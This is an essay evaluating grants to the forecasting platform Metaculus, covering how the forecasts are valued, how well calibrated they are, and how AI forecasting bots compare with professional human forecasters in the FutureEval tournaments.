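Some defenders thought forecasting was worth funding because it finds able people, even if nobody uses the forecasts. One listed forecasters who had gone on to do influential work on AI, including Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*. Abramovitch thought this was probably just selection, since talented people are good at forecasting and would have done well anyway.

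One lawyer's case is harder to explain this way. The lawyer said they were able to work with the research group Epoch AI only because of their record as one of the best forecasters on Metaculus. They co-wrote a report there on how fast robot production could grow. Abramovitch objected that this was a forecasting job, but the lawyer replied that most of the report was research and data collection.

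A public track record can help someone without the usual credentials, and Metaculus deserves some credit for that. But it would take many such cases to justify $11.25 million, and a funder who mainly wanted to find talent could run contests for much less. Contests need a site and a scoring system, so the funder would still have to spend something on a platform. It's also unclear how many of the people found this way end up doing the kind of work the foundation wanted.

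### What it would take to break even

Before the large grants, Sempere (2021), in *An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions*, rated a random sample of 200 questions on how close each was to a decision, how well it suited forecasters and how much was at stake, then multiplied the three ratings to estimate its value. Most questions scored low on closeness to a decision. For example, a question about the winning time in an Olympic 100 metres wouldn't affect anyone's plans.

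Sempere then supposed that good forecasts on each of the ten best questions were worth $2,000 a year. Metaculus had 1,818 questions with more than ten predictions, about nine times the sample, which gives roughly $180,000 a year for the best questions across the site. If these supplied 80% of the total value, the total would be about $225,000 a year. At that rate, Metaculus would take 50 years to repay its $11.25 million in platform grants.

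The estimate is weak evidence that the grants were too large. Sempere chose the $2,000 figure for the sake of argument and called the work rough. If each of the best questions were worth about $27,000, the same method would give $3 million a year, enough to repay the grants in under four years. A single useful forecast about a pandemic could easily be worth more than that. The estimate also leaves out the value of building a community of forecasters and of what Metaculus might contribute early in an emergency, when there is most to learn. Sempere's ratings are more informative than the dollar figure because they suggest that the site needed more questions close to real decisions.

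Another way to approach the problem is to ask how much better the forecasts would have to make other spending. As a purely illustrative case, suppose they raise the value of $300 million a year of grants by 1%. That is worth $3 million a year, so the platform grants pay for themselves in 3.75 years. The answer changes a great deal with either assumption:

| Grants affected each year | 0.1% better | 1% better | 5% better |
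|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 375 years | 37.5 years | 7.5 years |
| $100 million | 112.5 years | 11.25 years | 2.25 years |
| $300 million | 37.5 years | 3.75 years | 9 months |

Breaking even here means doing as much good as the foundation would have done by adding the same money to those other grants. Someone who shares Lifland's view that the best AI safety grants are much better than average would want a faster return. The calculation also leaves out the forecasters' unpaid time and any benefit to health departments or other users outside the foundation.

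Even 1% is a demanding figure. It could mean that forecasts inform one grant dollar in twenty and make that money 20% more effective. In the 2026 discussion, a researcher involved in a platform for forecasting social science results suggested splitting the estimate this way, into the share of spending that forecasts inform and how much they improve it. Abramovitch distrusted calculations that multiply a small percentage by a big number. The researcher replied that an organisation can track the share, since forecasts may inform only some of its work.

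The foundation could measure much of this. Its grantmakers could record the sum involved in a grant and their decision on it before and after they see a Metaculus forecast, which would show how much money the forecasts affect. To find out how much the forecasts help, the foundation could provide them for a random half of its grant investigations and later have someone compare the results without knowing which investigations had forecasts. It would also need to know what the grantmakers would have used instead, because a Metaculus forecast adds little if a free prediction market gives nearly the same probability.

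Since 2026 the alternative to Metaculus has increasingly been an AI forecaster. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) contrasts AI forecasters with teams of superforecasters, who cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, and with Metaculus, which covers only a small sample of questions of general interest. A grantmaker can now put almost any question to an AI cheaply. The crowd's forecasts will probably add less to decisions as a result, which means much of the return would have to come from the four and a half years since the May 2022 grant. That is long enough to recoup the spending if the forecasts made $300 million a year of grants 1% better, but far too short if they improved only $100 million a year by that much.

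## How good the forecasts are, and what the AI tournaments found

There is good evidence that Metaculus's forecasts are reasonably accurate. In October 2026 Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University published a study in *PNAS* of 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and the real-money prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, covering twelve subjects over ten years. According to the abstract in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, and this broadly held across the platforms.

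Metaculus probably supplied only a small share of the million, judging by how many questions it had in 2021, so its forecasts could be badly calibrated without changing the overall figure much. The finding that the pattern held across platforms is therefore more reassuring about Metaculus's calibration than that figure is.

The forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a question's life, according to an Israeli news report in Russian, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). They grew more accurate as the event approached, mainly because forecasters got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Planners need forecasters to make that distinction early too, because calibration alone doesn't show which threats to prepare for.

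Gilead's team also found that the platforms consistently overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. Someone reading a forecast that an AI milestone will arrive by some date should probably lower the probability a little, though it's unclear by how much, because the errors describe four platforms together and people betting money may have their own reasons to overrate dramatic events. The team's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, suggested that people can know the future earlier and more broadly than most assume. The *PNAS* version concluded more mildly that the forecasts were informative.

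### Forecasts about AI

The foundation first paid Metaculus to make predictions about AI, under the 2019 contract, and the work led to a tournament called Forecasting AI Progress. Metaculus ran it in rounds with different time horizons. For many questions, forecasters predicted a number, such as the record score on a test of AI systems.

Eli Lifland, who had forecast on Metaculus since March 2020, considered it one of the best-funded projects of its kind but guessed that it wouldn't affect important decisions. The questions drew only 25 to 35 forecasters each. Few people explained their reasoning at first, and when Metaculus began requiring three comments, most wrote very short ones. Lifland felt most of the skill in the deep learning round with the longest horizon lay in extending a trend and drawing a sensible curve around it.

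Thirty people are enough for a good median if they have all thought hard about the question. The lack of explanation is a bigger problem, because a researcher deciding what to work on can't do much with a predicted test score unless somebody explains what would raise or lower it. Lifland blamed the incentives. The leaderboard rewarded people for spending a little time on each of many questions, and anyone who published a good argument lost their advantage as the crowd moved towards their forecast. To climb the leaderboard, Lifland had spent several months forecasting on every question due to resolve within a year and a half.

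It's hard to tell whether Metaculus's forecasters expected AI to advance too slowly or too quickly. Lifland pointed to a tournament question on which the crowd underestimated progress because it hadn't adjusted enough after AI systems set new records. Gilead's team found that forecasters on four platforms, on average, tended to overestimate the pace of technology in general. Both could be right, since yes-or-no questions often ask whether a product or breakthrough will arrive by a deadline, and developers miss deadlines, while a single new model can make a test score jump. But one question and an average across platforms are weak evidence. A better answer would require scores for all of Metaculus's resolved AI questions, with yes-or-no and numerical questions scored separately.

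### How the bot tournaments work

The FutureEval bot tournaments provide much better evidence on how well AI can forecast. They offer $175,000 a year in prizes, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. The spring 2026 tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April and attracted 173 bots, 111 of them from outside Metaculus. Some belonged to individuals and others to start-ups such as Preseen, which builds AI forecasters.

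A typical bot searches the news, gives the results to one or more language models, and turns their answers into a forecast. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of search in parallel, took screenshots of the web pages that would settle a question, and combined several runs. Metaculus's own bots are simpler and give one model a news summary with instructions to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the question could turn out either way. The instructions also include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly, which is good advice because the platforms overrate wars and new technology.

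Metaculus has kept those instructions almost unchanged since 2024 so that it can compare models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best among the 65 model versions it ranked in the spring. That tournament was the first in which none of Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten, although one of them had come first in early 2025. This suggests that outside builders are now adding a good deal to what the models can do alone.

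The questions cover the same range of subjects as the main site and resolve within a few months. The spring tournament had 297 scored questions, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Ten Pro Forecasters answered about a third of them in a separate tournament, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. Metaculus then dropped any questions that both groups had answered but that it had annulled or had trouble resolving, which left 99 for the comparison.

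Metaculus uses a team of ten bots rather than the best single bot. It picks the ten that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer, because choosing them by their results on the shared questions would favour bots that had been lucky on those questions. It takes the median of the team's forecasts on yes-or-no questions, a rescaled median on multiple-choice questions, and an average of the distributions on numerical ones. It combines the Pros' forecasts in the same way. The community prediction is also calculated this way, except that it gives extra weight to newer forecasts.

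### Scoring the bots against the Pros

Metaculus compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. Its usual scoring, which *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* describes, measures a forecaster against the geometric mean of everyone else's forecasts. With only one opponent, that mean is just the opponent's forecast. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is therefore:

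100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome ÷ Pros' probability for the actual outcome)

Suppose the bots gave an event 70% and the Pros gave it 80%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70/0.80) = −13.4. If it doesn't, the bots had given the actual outcome 30% and the Pros 20%, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.30/0.20) = +40.5. The bots' average score would be positive only if events like this happened less than about 75% of the time. One question is therefore very weak evidence about which team is better, and a team can win most questions and still lose overall. Something close to this happened in spring 2026, when the Pros did better on 64% of questions but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

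The table shows the bots' average score in each season, from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Zero means the teams did equally well. The summer interval is approximate and calculated from the p-value that Wilson reported.

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
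| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

If the Pros gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a 50% chance, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 41%. A score of −1.25 means they gave it a little over 49%.

Metaculus was surprised that the bots didn't gain on the Pros over the first four seasons. By spring 2026 they had almost caught up, and the interval for that season doesn't overlap with the one for Q2 2025, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Metaculus also ran a bot tournament in autumn 2025, but the series has no score against the Pros for it, so it's unclear how sudden the change was. The spring interval is less than half as wide as the previous one, with about the same number of questions. Since the score is zero whenever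 the two teams agree, their forecasts had probably become more alike.

Metaculus warned that the spring result wasn't a tie, and the same caution applies to the summer result. Wilson gave a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. If the teams were equal, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. A small or noisy sample can give a high p-value even when one side is better, so this doesn't mean there is a 94% chance that the teams are equal. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a fairly large lead for either side. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it's also less precise.

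To show that the teams were equal for practical purposes, Metaculus would have to choose the largest gap that wouldn't matter and then rule out anything bigger. If it chose one point, and the scores varied as much as they did in the spring, it would need roughly 1,300 shared questions instead of 99.

The best individual forecasters were still human. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. But the Pro and bot teams had almost the same score, so combining forecasts seems to help the bots more than it helps the Pros. Combining them helps only when the bots are good. The ten-bot team scored −0.26 in the summer, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

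### Other contests between people and AI

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions and the site's most popular tournament for human forecasters. Metaculus's own bots finished 37th of 551, 23rd of 539 and 33rd of 1,130 in three Cups, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. More elaborate bots have done better. Alexander reported that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and Preseen's bot came third. On 20 August a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places.

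That standing comes from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville now thinks the models are close, but works with Preseen and so has an interest in the answer. De Neufville also compared the Cups to exhibition matches, which seems fair, because with about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, the winner needs a lot of luck.

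The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. ForecastBench is the institute's own test, and Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputed the result. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company mainly objected that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while AI systems now answer different questions and the institute adjusts for difficulty. In *Not So Fast*, it also objected that sports or climate records can settle many of the questions and that the best systems might be copying market prices.

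FutureEval avoids the problem with the old human scores because the Pros and the bots answer the same questions in the same season. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts, but some may still find betting odds on the same events to copy. Even so, two tests with different weaknesses have now produced nearly the same result, which makes it more likely that the best AI forecasters have come close to the best people on questions that resolve within months.

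### A public measure of AI, and a rival to the platform

The AI tournaments were arguably one of the better things the grants paid for. Companies that sell AI forecasts have reasons to exaggerate, and many claims that AI matches the best human forecasters rest on questions that had already resolved, where a model may have learned the answer in training. Live tests haven't reliably reproduced those results. Metaculus could run a live test because it already had the platform and the Pros, so the platform grants contributed to the tournament results along with the smaller award for tournaments. Metaculus also published four seasons in which the bots lost and didn't improve, which makes its later results easier to believe.

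But the Forecasting Research Institute announced the change several weeks before Metaculus did. Metaculus published its analysis of the spring tournament, Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), on 2 September, more than four months after the tournament closed. A foundation that mainly wanted to measure AI forecasters could probably have done so for far less than the platform grants cost.

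The same results weaken the case for the platform. Most of the money went towards a site where people make forecasts, and much of the demand for those forecasts could disappear if programs can make them as well and more cheaply. De Neufville estimated that a language model can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. For recent Cup questions, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville expects AI to be more useful to decision-makers because they can ask it why an outcome is likely, what would change it, and how it compares with many alternatives. Lifland found very little explanation of this kind in the AI-progress tournament.

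AI isn't quite a cheap substitute for the Pros yet. The team that nearly matched them combined ten bots, which Metaculus could choose only after seeing how they did on about 200 other questions. The top bot in the spring scored −4.51 by itself, and a customer who picks one bot without a similar track record could do much worse. Customers need someone to keep testing the bots so they know which ones to trust, and Metaculus could do that even if few people forecast on its site.

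### What people still contribute

The bots in these tournaments received finished questions with background and detailed rules for resolving them. Writing such questions is much of the work of forecasting, and Open Philanthropy concluded that it often takes a lot of skill and effort, especially for long-range forecasts. Lifland suggested finding two people with very different views about when AI will transform the world and asking about the earliest events on which they disagree. AI may also be able to write good questions, but the bots' scores against the Pros don't measure that.

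Somebody also has to decide how each question resolved. This is easy for most questions, and a program could probably do it. For the rest, customers need to trust whoever decides, and a company selling AI forecasts has an interest in resolving doubtful questions in its own favour. Metaculus is better placed to resolve them, though it would be less independent if it came to depend on fees from the companies whose bots it tests.

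The value of human judgment is harder to measure. Bots can't always read web pages that people can, and de Neufville thinks they are sometimes overconfident or miss connections, though people make those mistakes too. In the spring the bots did worse than the Pros on the 9 multiple-choice questions and better on the 21 numerical ones, but both samples were small. The best human forecasters already use AI for research, so the Pros' scores may include some help from the same models. An organisation deciding whether to keep paying human forecasters would most want to know whether a bot's forecasts improve when a Pro checks and corrects them, and FutureEval doesn't test that.

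All the scored questions in the spring tournament were due to resolve by the end of May 2026. A forecaster good at predicting next quarter's car deliveries may have no special insight into AI or pandemics in the 2030s, and it will be years before anyone can score the bots or the Pros on those questions.
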